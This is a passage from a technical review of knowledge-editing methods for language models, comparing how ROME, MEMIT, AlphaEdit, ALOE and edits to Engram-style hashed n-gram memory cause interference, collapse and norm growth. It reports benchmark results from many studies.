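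Huang and colleagues found a similar split. Facts whose parameters tended to move together were more likely to change when they should, but the similarity and density of the keys better predicted unwanted changes. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) compares internal representations instead of gradients. It links any two facts whose representations have a cosine similarity above 0.7 and finds large clusters of linked facts in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3, where an edit to one fact is likely to affect many others.

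The best evidence that overlap causes damage comes from unlearning, which aims to remove a model's knowledge of particular entities. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed entities from a Llama 3.1 model and a Qwen2.5 model and tested what the models still knew about other entities, using another language model to grade the answers from 0 to 1. They counted two entities as aligned if their whitened representations had a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more in at least one layer.

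| Entities removed | Average loss for the test entities | Average loss for unrelated entities |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the test entities | 0.331 | 0.082 |
| Same number, chosen at random | 0.052 | 0.027 |

Li and colleagues chose which entities to remove based on overlap and then observed the damage, which is more convincing than a correlation found afterwards. The aligned names had little text in common, but their meanings were moderately similar, which may explain part of the effect. The comparison with random entities matched only the number removed, and the models may have forgotten the random ones less thoroughly. The result supports shared storage of some kind, but it doesn't show that the sharing is random, as hashing would require.

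### Does an edit overwrite the old fact?

In the sketch account, an edit replaces a stored value and part of the change leaks to other facts. Holmov and colleagues tested whether the old value disappears by looking for one set of weights whose removal would undo many different edits.

For each of three models, they made 3,000 separate ROME edits, every one producing its own version of the same matrix. They then trained a single mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the matrix, that sets some of the matrix's weights to zero. The training goals were to make the old answer more likely than the new one, remove few weights, and keep the model's other predictions close to the original's. If each edit depended on different weights, no single mask could undo them all. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts together and applied the mask to one of the edited layers.

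The table shows how often each model preferred the old answer. The last column covers edits the researchers hadn't used to train the mask.

| Method | Model | Weights removed | Old answer preferred without the mask | Old answer preferred with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 0.2% | 82% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 79% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 7.2% | 74% |
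| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 0.2% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 0.0% | 70% |

The mask for ROME also worked on ten types of relation it wasn't trained on, reversing 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2.

To see how the edits worked, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer directly raised the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer raised the new answer's score about 35 times as much as it had raised the old one's. Later attention layers also raised the new answer's score much more than usual, while later MLP layers behaved much as before. The mask largely removed the extra contribution from attention. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits succeed through "overattention", in which later layers attend so strongly to the edited signal that the old fact can't reach the output. When they applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

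The mask works on new edits, which is strong evidence that editing does not literally overwrite the old fact. A mask trained on other facts contains no information about the Space Needle, so if it makes the model answer "Seattle" again, that answer must still be stored in the remaining weights. In an ordinary hash table, overwriting a cell destroys the old value, and no general procedure could recover it.

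The result is easier to reconcile with a linear memory. ROME adds a term to the original matrix, so the old information is still part of the sum, and weakening the added term can bring the old answer back. Zeroing the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most reversed more than 90% of edits, without any trained mask. The trained mask needed to remove far fewer weights, and only 18% of those were among the most heavily changed. The weights it removed were concentrated in a few output dimensions, which suggests that edits to different facts push the layer's output partly in the same direction.

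The evidence for overattention is less direct. Holmov and colleagues measured how much the attention layers added to the answer's score. That amount can rise even if the model attends to the subject no more than before, because an attention head that copies a much stronger signal adds more to the score. The drop from 98% to 38% would be more informative alongside a random mask of the same size, because removing a tenth of a layer's weights might make editing harder whichever weights are removed.

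Jacques Thibodeau, an independent researcher, had earlier described edited facts as "loud", and an example from Benz and colleagues fits this description. In the original GPT-2 XL, the first sign of Elon Musk's birthplace, South Africa, appeared among the model's top ten candidate words in layer 39. After a ROME edit changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top candidate in layer 24. This is only one fact, but the edited answer emerged 15 layers earlier, so the model is unlikely to have produced it in the usual way.

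Interference grows with the size of an edit, so larger edits would also cause more side effects. If other layers still supply the old answer, the edit has to be large enough to outweigh them. Storing a fact in several places may therefore make it harder to edit without side effects, even though the extra copies protect it from accidental damage.

### When the old answer returns

If the old fact survives an edit, the right prompt should bring it back. Xie and colleagues call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain question but returns to the old one when certain text precedes it. They tried three kinds of text: a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question such as whether Joe Biden is the president of the United States.

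The table shows their results for Llama 3 with the Wikipedia summaries. It also gives each method's score on preserving other answers.

| Method | Other answers preserved | Old answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| MEND | 48% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning | 52% | 49% |
| ROME | 85% | 55% |
| MEMIT | 86% | 53% |
| PMET | 90% | 70% |
| AlphaEdit | 89% | 73% |

PMET and AlphaEdit preserved other answers best, but their edits also failed most often, as we would expect if weaker edits do less damage but are easier to override. On the question about the old answer, however, all the methods failed at similar rates, between 29% and 40%, so the trade-off may depend on the prompt.

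These rates overstate how often edits fail in normal use. Xie and colleagues built the test from cases where the added text had already been found to bring back the old answer, and all three kinds of text mention that answer, which could make any model more likely to repeat it. Their analysis of the model's layers is more informative. At the subject's last token, the old answer always ranked below the new one in the early layers, so the text hadn't restored it there. Particular attention heads in later layers supplied it. The model can therefore recover an old answer without using the edited value.

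This also weakens the case for using edits to locate facts. If an edit works by overpowering the old answer, it may succeed in any layer from which later attention can pick up the signal, whether or not the fact was stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Peter Hase and others, reports evidence for this. Benz and colleagues summarize it as showing that the best layer to edit is largely unrelated to the one that causal tracing identifies. In the example of Musk's birthplace, tracing pointed to layer 7 and ROME's default was layer 17, but editing either layer gave similar results.

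## Long runs of edits and methods that avoid overlap

If each edit slightly alters other facts, a long series of edits should do noticeable damage. Researchers test this with sequential editing, changing a model's facts one at a time or in small batches without restoring the original weights between edits.

Random overlap would damage other facts gradually. The typical overlap between random keys is $1/\sqrt D$ for a layer with $D$ neurons, so $n$ equally large edits in unrelated directions shift another fact's value by about $\sqrt{n/D}$ times the size of one edit. In GPT-J, that is 35% after 2,000 edits, 55% after 5,000 and 78% after 10,000. Facts with small decoding margins would fail first, and others would follow.

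### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Early in 2024, Akshat Gupta and others reported that models slowly lose earlier edits and general abilities as edits accumulate, and that a single edit can then destroy nearly all of them at once. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports that after such a "disabling edit", the model repeats one word, can't recall earlier edits and can't take new ones.

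Newer methods last longer, but most still collapse. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) made up to 10,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time, to each of several models. The table shows how often the new answer was the model's top prediction (efficacy) and how often the model still answered correctly about neighbours of the edited subjects (specificity). Specificity is low from the start because the unedited Llama 3 gets only 22% of these answers right by this strict standard.

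| Model and method | Efficacy, 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 | Specificity, 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 13.8% | 7.6% | 2.3% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% | 13.7% | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% | 21.5% | 14.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The decline in GPT-J could come from accumulating crosstalk. After 5,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the model had lost half its correct answers about neighbours but kept nearly all the edits. The drops to zero in Llama 3 don't fit a gradual build-up of crosstalk.

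General abilities can collapse even earlier. Liu, Liu and Li also tested an editor that didn't protect earlier edits. After 300 edits, Llama 3 scored 57 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. After 2,000 edits it scored 10, which is what a model would get by always choosing the same one of four options. By then, random overlap would have shifted a typical value by only 37% of an edit.

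Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, tested AlphaEdit on up to 10,000 edits, made in batches of 100. Llama 3's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. That is worse than guessing, so the model had probably mostly stopped giving usable answers. Its score on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones held up until about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply.

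One of Suresh and Hariharan's results is hard to believe. The efficacy of edits to GPT-J was 99.8% after 2,000 edits, 48.3% after 5,000 and 97.8% after 10,000. A memory ruined by overlap wouldn't recover after 5,000 more edits. Liu, Liu and Li found no such dip, and Suresh and Hariharan acknowledge that the recovery may be an evaluation error.

### A mistake in ROME's code

The faulty divisor behind GPT-2 XL's collapse after the edit about China came from a mismatch between keys. ROME's formula should use $\bar k$, the key averaged over random introductory texts, throughout, but in two places the released code used $k_u$, the key from the prompt without any introduction. One of these places was the divisor, which became

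$$\bar k^{\top}C^{-1}k_u \quad\text{instead of}\quad \bar k^{\top}C^{-1}\bar k.$$

The faulty divisor measures how much the two keys for the same subject overlap. The keys are usually similar, so the mistake rarely matters. But *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that the divisor averaged only 0.04 for edits that made GPT-2 XL collapse, compared with 9.60 for ordinary edits. Dividing by such a small number made the weight change hundreds of times larger.

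Single-token subjects at the start of the prompt cause the collapse because GPT-2 XL and GPT-J represent the first token, which has no earlier text to attend to, very differently from later tokens. Llama models usually don't collapse because their tokenizers put a special token first. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, the Llama models collapsed too.

Using the averaged key throughout prevented the damage. The worst perplexity after any of these edits to GPT-2 XL fell from 26,085 to 71, close to the unedited model's 69. However, the edits then worked on only 5% of the original prompts, because each prompt's own key barely overlapped with the averaged one. Adding random text before the prompts raised this to 100%. These collapses therefore happened because two keys for the same subject overlapped too little, whereas in the sketch account, damage comes from too much overlap between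 different subjects.

Gupta and colleagues independently found the same mistake and tested the repair on 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. CounterFact's usual scores only compare the new answer with the old one, so a model with no preference between them would score about 50% on every measure.

| Edits to GPT-J | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each made separately, repaired code | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
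| 5,000 in a row, original code | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| 5,000 in a row, repaired code | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |

Fixing the code preserved nearly all the earlier edits, but it recovered only 7 of the 29 points of specificity lost over the long run of edits. Those 7 points probably understate the harm from the mistake, because specificity can hardly fall below 50%. Still, specificity fell by 21 points even with the corrected code, and that loss could come from shared storage or from something else that accumulates.

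### Weights that grow with every edit

The main rival explanation is that editing makes the weights too large. The norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that the norm of the edited matrices in Llama 3 rose with every edit, in total more than tenfold with MEMIT and twofold with AlphaEdit, while matrices in other layers stayed the same. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that the norm also grew steadily in GPT-2 XL with all four methods tested, and that the model's general abilities declined.

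In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm of one GPT-J matrix from 106 to 20,947. For the matrix to grow this much through equally large edits in unrelated directions, each edit would need twice the norm of the original matrix. Compound growth of 0.053% per edit would give the same total.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why growth compounds. In a simplified version of the update that leaves out the correction $C$, an edit changes only the part of the matrix that acts on the edited key $k_n$. It follows that

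$$\lVert W_n\rVert^2=\lVert W_{n-1}\rVert^2+\frac{\lVert v_n^{\text{new}}\rVert^2-\lVert v_n^{\text{old}}\rVert^2}{\lVert k_n\rVert^2}.$$

The matrix's norm grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that as the norm grows, the new values lengthen faster than the old ones, so each edit makes the next one larger. In Llama 3 and GPT-J, they measured roughly exponential growth in the norm, and editing got worse as it rose.

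They then broke this cycle by rescaling every new value to a fixed length measured on the unedited model. The table shows the results after all 20,877 CounterFact edits, made one at a time.

| Model | Specificity before editing | MEMIT: efficacy | MEMIT: specificity | Fixed length: efficacy | Fixed length: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 89.8% | 51.0% | 49.1% | 98.0% | 60.4% |
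| GPT-J | 83.7% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 86.2% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 90.4% | 73.2% |

Fixing the length prevented the collapse, even though it doesn't spread the keys apart. This is strong evidence that overlap between keys isn't enough to cause a collapse unless the edits also grow.

But the experiment doesn't rule out overlap as a cause. In *AnyEdit++*, Tian, He and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on crosstalk that depends on both key overlap and the size of the edits, so keeping the edits small reduces crosstalk even if the overlaps stay the same. Specificity also still fell by 13 to 29 points. Random overlap could explain a loss of this kind, because after 20,877 equal-sized edits to GPT-J it would shift a typical value by 113% of a full edit.

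A steady norm doesn't guarantee that facts survive, either. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) shows that multiplying a matrix by random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect its outputs, doesn't change its norm. This multiplication would still scramble the values that the layer returns.

### Increasing the overlap on purpose

Liu, Liu and Li tested overlap more directly. They compared the usual keys, taken from the last token of the subject, with keys taken from the last token of the prompt. Prompts often end in a common word such as "is", so the second kind of key was much more similar across edits. Both versions protected earlier edits.

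After 300 edits to Llama 3, efficacy was 96.8% with subject keys and 54.7% with last-token keys. After 2,000 edits, it was still 95.6% with subject keys, but with last-token keys it had fallen to zero and the MMLU score had collapsed. Qwen3 and GPT-J followed the same pattern. More overlap thus went with much faster collapse, as the sketch account predicts. However, the end of the prompt may also be a poor place to write a fact, since in causal tracing, attention mattered more there than the MLP. Measuring efficacy after a single edit at each position would help separate the two explanations.

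Another of their comparisons suggests that overlap and norm growth are connected. An editor protects earlier edits by adding their keys to the matrix that determines which directions to avoid. Liu, Liu and Li prove that this keeps the total weight change smaller, provided the edits don't pull in opposite directions. Without protection, edits with overlapping keys reinforce one another and the norm grows faster. When the researchers protected the keys of randomly chosen facts instead, the weights also grew less than with no protection, but editing worked less well. The benefit therefore depends on avoiding the directions that earlier edits used.

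### Writing where preserved facts have no weight

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the overlap between edits and the facts to be preserved. If no preserved key has a component along a certain direction, changing the weights along that direction can't affect any of those facts. These directions form the null space of the preserved keys.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and returns a single number, using the weights $W=(2,3,0)$. It must preserve two facts with keys $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$, whose values are 2 and 5. AlphaEdit puts the preserved keys into the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and multiplies it by its transpose:

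$$K_0K_0^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ are directions at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the preserved keys lie along that direction. The third direction has an eigenvalue of zero because both keys are zero at the third neuron. AlphaEdit builds the projection matrix $P$ from such unused directions. Multiplying a weight change by $P$ keeps only the part of the change that lies along them.

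Suppose an edit should raise the value for a new key, $(2,0,1)$, from 4 to 10. The smallest change to $W$ that does this is to add $(2.4,0,1.2)$, but that also changes the preserved values from 2 and 5 to 4.4 and 7.4. AlphaEdit can only change the third weight, so it adds $(0,0,6)$, which raises the new key's value to 10 and leaves the preserved values unchanged. The full method also penalizes large changes and changes to earlier edits, so it may not reach the new value exactly.

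For real models, Fang and colleagues estimated $K_0K_0^{\top}$ from the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 98.9% and a specificity of 67.9%, compared with 65.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. Scores on six tests of general ability stayed at their original level for 3,000 edits.

Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the efficacy and specificity scores, but the edited models wrote incoherent text. This continued after they fixed a fault in the code that had also garbled the unedited models' text. They couldn't tell whether the editing or another fault was responsible. AlphaEdit's efficacy reached only 45% on Gemma 2, possibly because that model rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream.

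AlphaEdit doesn't remove all the harmful overlap, because specificity in Llama 3 still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. One reason is that the real null space is usually empty. An MLP layer in this model has 14,336 neurons, and 100,000 varied keys use every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit therefore treats any eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero, so preserved facts receive a small part of each edit. Liu, Liu and Li found that this leakage kept growing over 2,000 edits and often exceeded MEMIT's.

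That result makes sense because ROME's formula already minimizes the total squared disturbance to the sampled keys. If those keys span every direction, a projection that writes the same new value exactly can't reduce that total further.

AlphaEdit's advantage may therefore come largely from its other parts, which limit the size of each update and protect earlier edits. When Liu, Liu and Li protected earlier edits in every locate-then-edit method and edited one fact at a time, MEMIT lasted longer than AlphaEdit on Llama 3. So AlphaEdit's success is only weak evidence that overlap with preserved facts caused the original damage.

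### When the free space runs out

Even an exact null space has limited room for edits. In the three-neuron example, the first edit uses the only free direction, so any new edit must change either the first edited fact or a preserved one. Suppose a second edit should make the key $(0,1,1)$ return 5. If the preserved facts are to stay the same, the third weight has to fall from 6 to 2, and the first edited key then returns 6 instead of 10.

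AlphaEdit calculates its projection once, from the original facts. *EvoEdit* (2025) found that earlier edits' keys soon have large components in the directions that this fixed projection leaves open to new edits. BetaEdit recalculates the projection every 1,000 edits to include earlier edits, and adds a penalty for leakage. With both changes, Llama 3 still had an efficacy of 73.2% and an MMLU score of 57.4 after 10,000 edits. With either change alone, efficacy was zero and the MMLU score was 10.

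Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MuEdit*, studied edits in different domains, such as factual knowledge, safety and sentiment classification. An update that preserves two domains must lie in both null spaces. The researchers measure how much room is lost by

$$1-\frac{\text{dimensions free in both domains}}{\text{dimensions free in the more crowded domain}}.$$

If one domain leaves 1,000 free dimensions, another leaves 800, and only 200 are free in both, the index is 0.75. With existing methods, including AlphaEdit, models often lost edits in earlier domains when later domains were edited, and how much they lost depended on which domains were combined. Liang and colleagues' method edits compatible domains next to each other and, where the conflict is still high, stops protecting the directions that matter least. Models edited this way kept more of their edits. This is consistent with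 a shortage of free directions causing the forgetting, but relaxing the protection also makes new edits easier to write, whatever the cause.

### Reducing the overlap between written values

Edits can also interfere through the values they write. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, write the weight change for edit $a$ as $\Delta_a=r_au_a^{\top}$. Here $r_a$ is the change the editor wants in the layer's output, and $u_a$ depends on the key. The interaction between two edits is then

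$$\langle\Delta_a,\Delta_b\rangle=(r_a\cdot r_b)(u_a\cdot u_b),$$

so it vanishes if either the keys or the written changes are at right angles.

The editor normally finds each $r_a$ separately and can't compare it with thousands of others. Chen and colleagues' method, sparse target optimization, instead adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute entries of $r_a$. This pushes unimportant entries towards zero, so two edits should share fewer large entries. The method then passes the result to an existing editor such as MEMIT.

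All 2,000 edits were made in a single batch, so these results concern interference between simultaneous edits rather than gradual decline. The table compares MEMIT on CounterFact with and without the penalty. An edit counts as accurate only if the model generates the exact new answer. The last two columns show how often the model's top prediction on other prompts stayed the same after editing.

| Model | Accuracy, MEMIT | Accuracy, with penalty | Prediction unchanged, MEMIT | Prediction unchanged, with penalty |
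|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 75.0% | 87.6% | 62.9% | 67.1% |
| GPT-J | 99.4% | 99.5% | 72.6% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 92.3% | 99.9% | 41.9% | 70.0% |

After 10,000 edits to Qwen2.5, adding the penalty to MEMIT raised accuracy from 5.7% to 59.0%, but the share of other predictions that stayed the same rose from 8.2% to only 19.7%. After 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, adding the penalty to AlphaEdit raised accuracy from 86.8% to 99.2% and the share of unchanged predictions from 60.5% to 75.4%. AlphaEdit's projection had therefore left some avoidable interference.

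In Qwen2.5, the penalty reduced the average size of $r_a\cdot r_b$ from 541 to 251. That fits the overlap explanation, but a dot product depends on length as well as angle. If every $r_a$ had become about a third shorter without changing direction, the dot products would have fallen just as much. Chen and colleagues argue that the vectors didn't simply shrink, because the largest entries kept their size while small ones shrank, and because strengthening MEMIT's existing penalty on length made the results worse. Reporting the angles between the written changes would show more directly whether their directions changed.

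Even perfectly orthogonal changes wouldn't protect other facts completely. Suppose two edits of size 1 each send 10% of their change to the same unrelated fact. Together they shift the fact's value by 0.20 if the changes point the same way and by 0.14 if they are at right angles. The method therefore makes interference accumulate more slowly, but it doesn't stop a single edit from affecting other facts.

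### Giving each edit its own address

Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, separate editing into two problems. The write problem is what to add to the layer's output, and the address problem is when to add it. In ROME and MEMIT, the overlap between keys settles the address problem as a by-product. ALOE trains an address for each edit and leaves the original matrix $W$ unchanged. For an activation vector $h$, the layer returns

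$$Wh+\sum_i g_i(h)\,u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the change written by edit $i$ and $g_i(h)$ is a gate between 0 and 1. The gate compares the direction of $h$ with the edit's address and is exactly zero if the match is too weak. In the linear methods, by contrast, a weak match still lets through a small part of the edit.

ALOE learns the addresses from rewordings that should open the gate, unrelated prompts that should leave it closed, and prompts about the same subject but a different relation. The last group matters because ROME gives all facts about one subject the same key. In a separate test, the learned addresses picked out the right fact from others about the same subject 86% of the time, compared with 31% for the raw activations. The activations therefore contain information that distinguishes these facts, but comparing them directly mostly misses it. So at least some collisions come from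 how editors compare keys, and the model may not have stored the facts in the same place.

Li, Xu and Xu tested ALOE on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three benchmarks, making between 839 and 1,301 edits per run. ALOE's efficacy was 95.5% to 99.9%, and it preserved 98.1% to 100% of answers to unrelated prompts. AlphaEdit preserved 32.5% of those answers on CounterFact with Llama 3.1. When the researchers left out the step that sets the gates' thresholds, ALOE's preservation score fell by 96.5 points, so the closed gates protected the other answers.

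But ALOE's edits generalized less well, scoring between 21.7% and 47.2%, whereas AlphaEdit reached 81.3% on CounterFact with Llama 3.1. In a sample of ALOE's edits to that model, the gate opened to an average of 0.86 for the original wording but only 0.06 for rewordings. Edits that rarely take effect have few chances to do harm, and GRACE, an older method that keeps edits in an external codebook, is an extreme example. It preserved at least 97% of unrelated answers but almost never applied an edit to a reworded question.

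ALOE also avoids interference by using more storage. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, each edit adds about 18,400 numbers, most of them for its address. The edits no longer have to share the original weights, so the method is more like an ordinary table with one entry per edit than a sketch.

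## Language models that contain a real hash table

ALOE adds separately addressed storage to a model after training. Several language models released in 2026 have such storage from the start, as a large hash table next to their usual layers. Researchers can use these models to compare changes to a real hashed memory with changes to ordinary weights.

The best-known design is Engram, which the AI company DeepSeek and Peking University introduced in January 2026. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*.

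### How Engram looks up a phrase

Engram looks up short runs of tokens, called n-grams. It first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space, so "Apple" and "apple" count as one token. At each position, it then takes the last two tokens as one n-gram and the last three as another.

There are too many possible n-grams for each to have its own row in a table, so Engram hashes them. For each n-gram length, it has several hash functions, called heads, each with its own table. A head turns the n-gram into a row number, and that row holds a vector learned in training. The tables don't contain the n-grams themselves, so Engram, like a sketch, can't check whether a row was meant for the n-gram it is looking up.

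Engram joins the rows from all the heads into one long vector $e$. A learned matrix $W_V$ turns $e$ into the vector that Engram adds to the residual stream, but a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 scales it first:

$$\text{output}=\alpha\,W_V e,\qquad \alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar h\cdot\bar k}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Here $\bar h$ is the token's current vector, which already reflects earlier text, and $\bar k$ is $W_K e$, where $W_K$ is another learned matrix. Engram rescales both vectors to a length of about $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is their number of dimensions. The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The gate is meant to suppress rows that don't fit the context, either because of a collision or because the phrase has several meanings.

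The gate is very sensitive to the angle between the two vectors. With 2,560 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 gives a gate of 0.99, and a cosine of −0.1 gives less than 0.01. But vectors at right angles give 0.5, so the gate blocks an irrelevant memory only if training has made the cosine negative. Each gate also scales the whole lookup, so it can't remove one bad row and keep the rest.

DeepSeek (2026) built a larger version into DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram. Engram has two modules, in the second and fifteenth layers. Each module looks up n-grams of two, three and four tokens, with eight heads per length. Each head has a table of about 16 million rows of 256 numbers. For each token, the model therefore reads 48 rows, or about 12,000 of the 196 billion numbers.

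Engram's heads resemble the rows of a count-min sketch, but a count-min sketch returns only the smallest of its readings, whereas Engram adds up the contributions of all its heads. Suppose the training text contains 48 million different three-token n-grams, or three for each of the 16 million rows in a head's table. In each head, an n-gram shares its row with about three others. Two n-grams that collide in one head have a one-in-16-million chance of colliding in any other head, so across the eight heads an n-gram shares one row with each of about 24 others. If an editor spread a change evenly over the n-gram's eight rows, those 24 would each receive about an eighth of it before gating, and other three-token n-grams would receive none. Editing such a table would partially affect a few other items, which falls between the literal and linear versions of the sketch hypothesis.

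### What the model loses without the table

Cheng and colleagues switched off Engram's output in a 27-billion-parameter model without retraining it. The model kept only 29% to 44% of its original performance on factual benchmarks, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. Some of the loss may have occurred because the model never ran without the table during training, but a general breakdown would have badly damaged reading comprehension too.

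Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, did the same to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by setting every row to zero.

| Benchmark | Score with the tables | Points lost without them |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (questions about little-known subjects) | 52.4 | 36.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| NQ-open (questions typed into Google) | 32.7 | 9.3 |
| CMMLU (exam questions in Chinese) | 89.5 | 8.1 |

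The model's answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong. Its score fell by 70% on PopQA but by 17% on TriviaQA, so its ordinary layers still hold much of the better-known information. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another model with hashed n-gram tables, lost 12.9 of its 39.6 points on PopQA.

The gates show when the model relies on the table. For the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one gate in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". When Chen and colleagues compressed the table to about one bit per number, the model's answer changed from the correct author, Anthony Burgess, to another novelist, Ellen Gilchrist. Compression lowered the model's PopQA score by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points for the most popular quarter.

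### Removing collisions

If collisions were a serious problem for such a memory, removing them should improve the model. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (Lin, 2026) tests this with a variant called Engram-Nine, which uses a minimal perfect hash function to give each of the 100,000 most frequent n-grams of each length its own row. A stored fingerprint identifies these n-grams, and all others go through ordinary hashing. To keep the number of parameters the same, Lin reduced the hashed tables from 500,000 rows to 400,000.

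The change made no measurable difference. After training on about 82 million tokens, the average loss on new text was 4.480 with the separate rows and 4.481 without them, and runs with different random seeds differed by about ten times that gap. The separate rows served about 55% of the model's two-token lookups and 23% of its three-token ones, so rare use does not explain the result.

Lin suggests that collisions help prevent overfitting, because n-grams that share a row can't each have a vector fitted closely to a few examples. Early in training, the model made better predictions after frequent n-grams than after rare ones. This later reversed, and did so sooner without collisions. Lin acknowledges that this is only a correlation.

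Lin also found that the gate kept favouring frequent n-grams after the model's predictions for them got worse, so the model may have made poor use of the cleaner rows. This may be specific to a small model with little training, because Chen and colleagues found that the gates in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash favour rare n-grams.

A simpler explanation is that sharing rows does little harm to frequent n-grams. They supply most of the training examples for their rows, so training fits those rows mainly to them. Sharing then mostly harms rare n-grams, which have little effect on the average loss.

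Collisions that are harmless in training could still cause problems in editing, because the rows, the gate and the later layers all adapt to one another during training, while an edit changes some rows and leaves everything else fixed.

### Editing facts through the table

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for editing facts through an n-gram memory. It was tested on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in n-gram embeddings. The model looks up n-grams of two, three and four tokens, with four heads per length. It averages the twelve results with the token's ordinary embedding before the first layer, without a gate.

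The main difficulty is that a memory's address is a string of words, and people can ask about a fact in many ways. If "Space" and "Needle" are single tokens, the prompt "The city of the Space Needle is" activates three n-grams that end in "Needle": "Space Needle", "the Space Needle" and "of the Space Needle". The question "Where is Seattle's Space Needle?" shares only "Space Needle" with that prompt.

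EngramEdit therefore starts by having the model generate four rewordings of the prompt, with different words before the subject. It then searches for one change to the memory's output at the subject's last token that makes the model give the new answer for the original prompt and all four rewordings. This resembles ROME's search for a new value, including the limit on changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".

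The last step divides the change among the n-grams. Let $A$ be a table with a row for each wording and a column for each n-gram, containing a 1 where the wording activates the n-gram. If $B$ contains the desired changes, EngramEdit chooses the n-gram updates $u_j$, which form the rows of $U$, to minimize

$$\lVert AU-B\rVert_F^2+\sum_j\lambda_j\lVert u_j\rVert^2.$$

The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short or frequent n-grams, because unrelated text is more likely to contain them. The method solves this for a batch of edits at once, so n-grams that several edits share get a compromise between those edits.

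With Cai and colleagues' settings, editing with a single prompt whose three n-grams are all rare would put 57% of the change in the four-token n-gram, 31% in the three-token one and 8% in the two-token one. A new wording that shares only the two-token n-gram would then receive 8% of the edit. Editing with five wordings that have only the two-token n-gram in common would raise that n-gram's share to 31%, so using several wordings helps even with wordings that weren't used in the edit.

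Cai and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. They compared EngramEdit with editors that change the model's ordinary layers and with two simpler ways of training the memory. LongCat-Flash-Lite is a mixture-of-experts model, so its MLP layers consist of many small networks called experts, and each token uses only a few. MoEEdit changes the experts in one layer and, like AlphaEdit, is designed to avoid directions that other facts use.

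| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Fine-tuning of experts | 94.9% | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| MoEEdit | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| Memory training, subject's n-grams | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| Memory training, all n-grams in the prompt | 93.9% | 40.7% | 66.6% |
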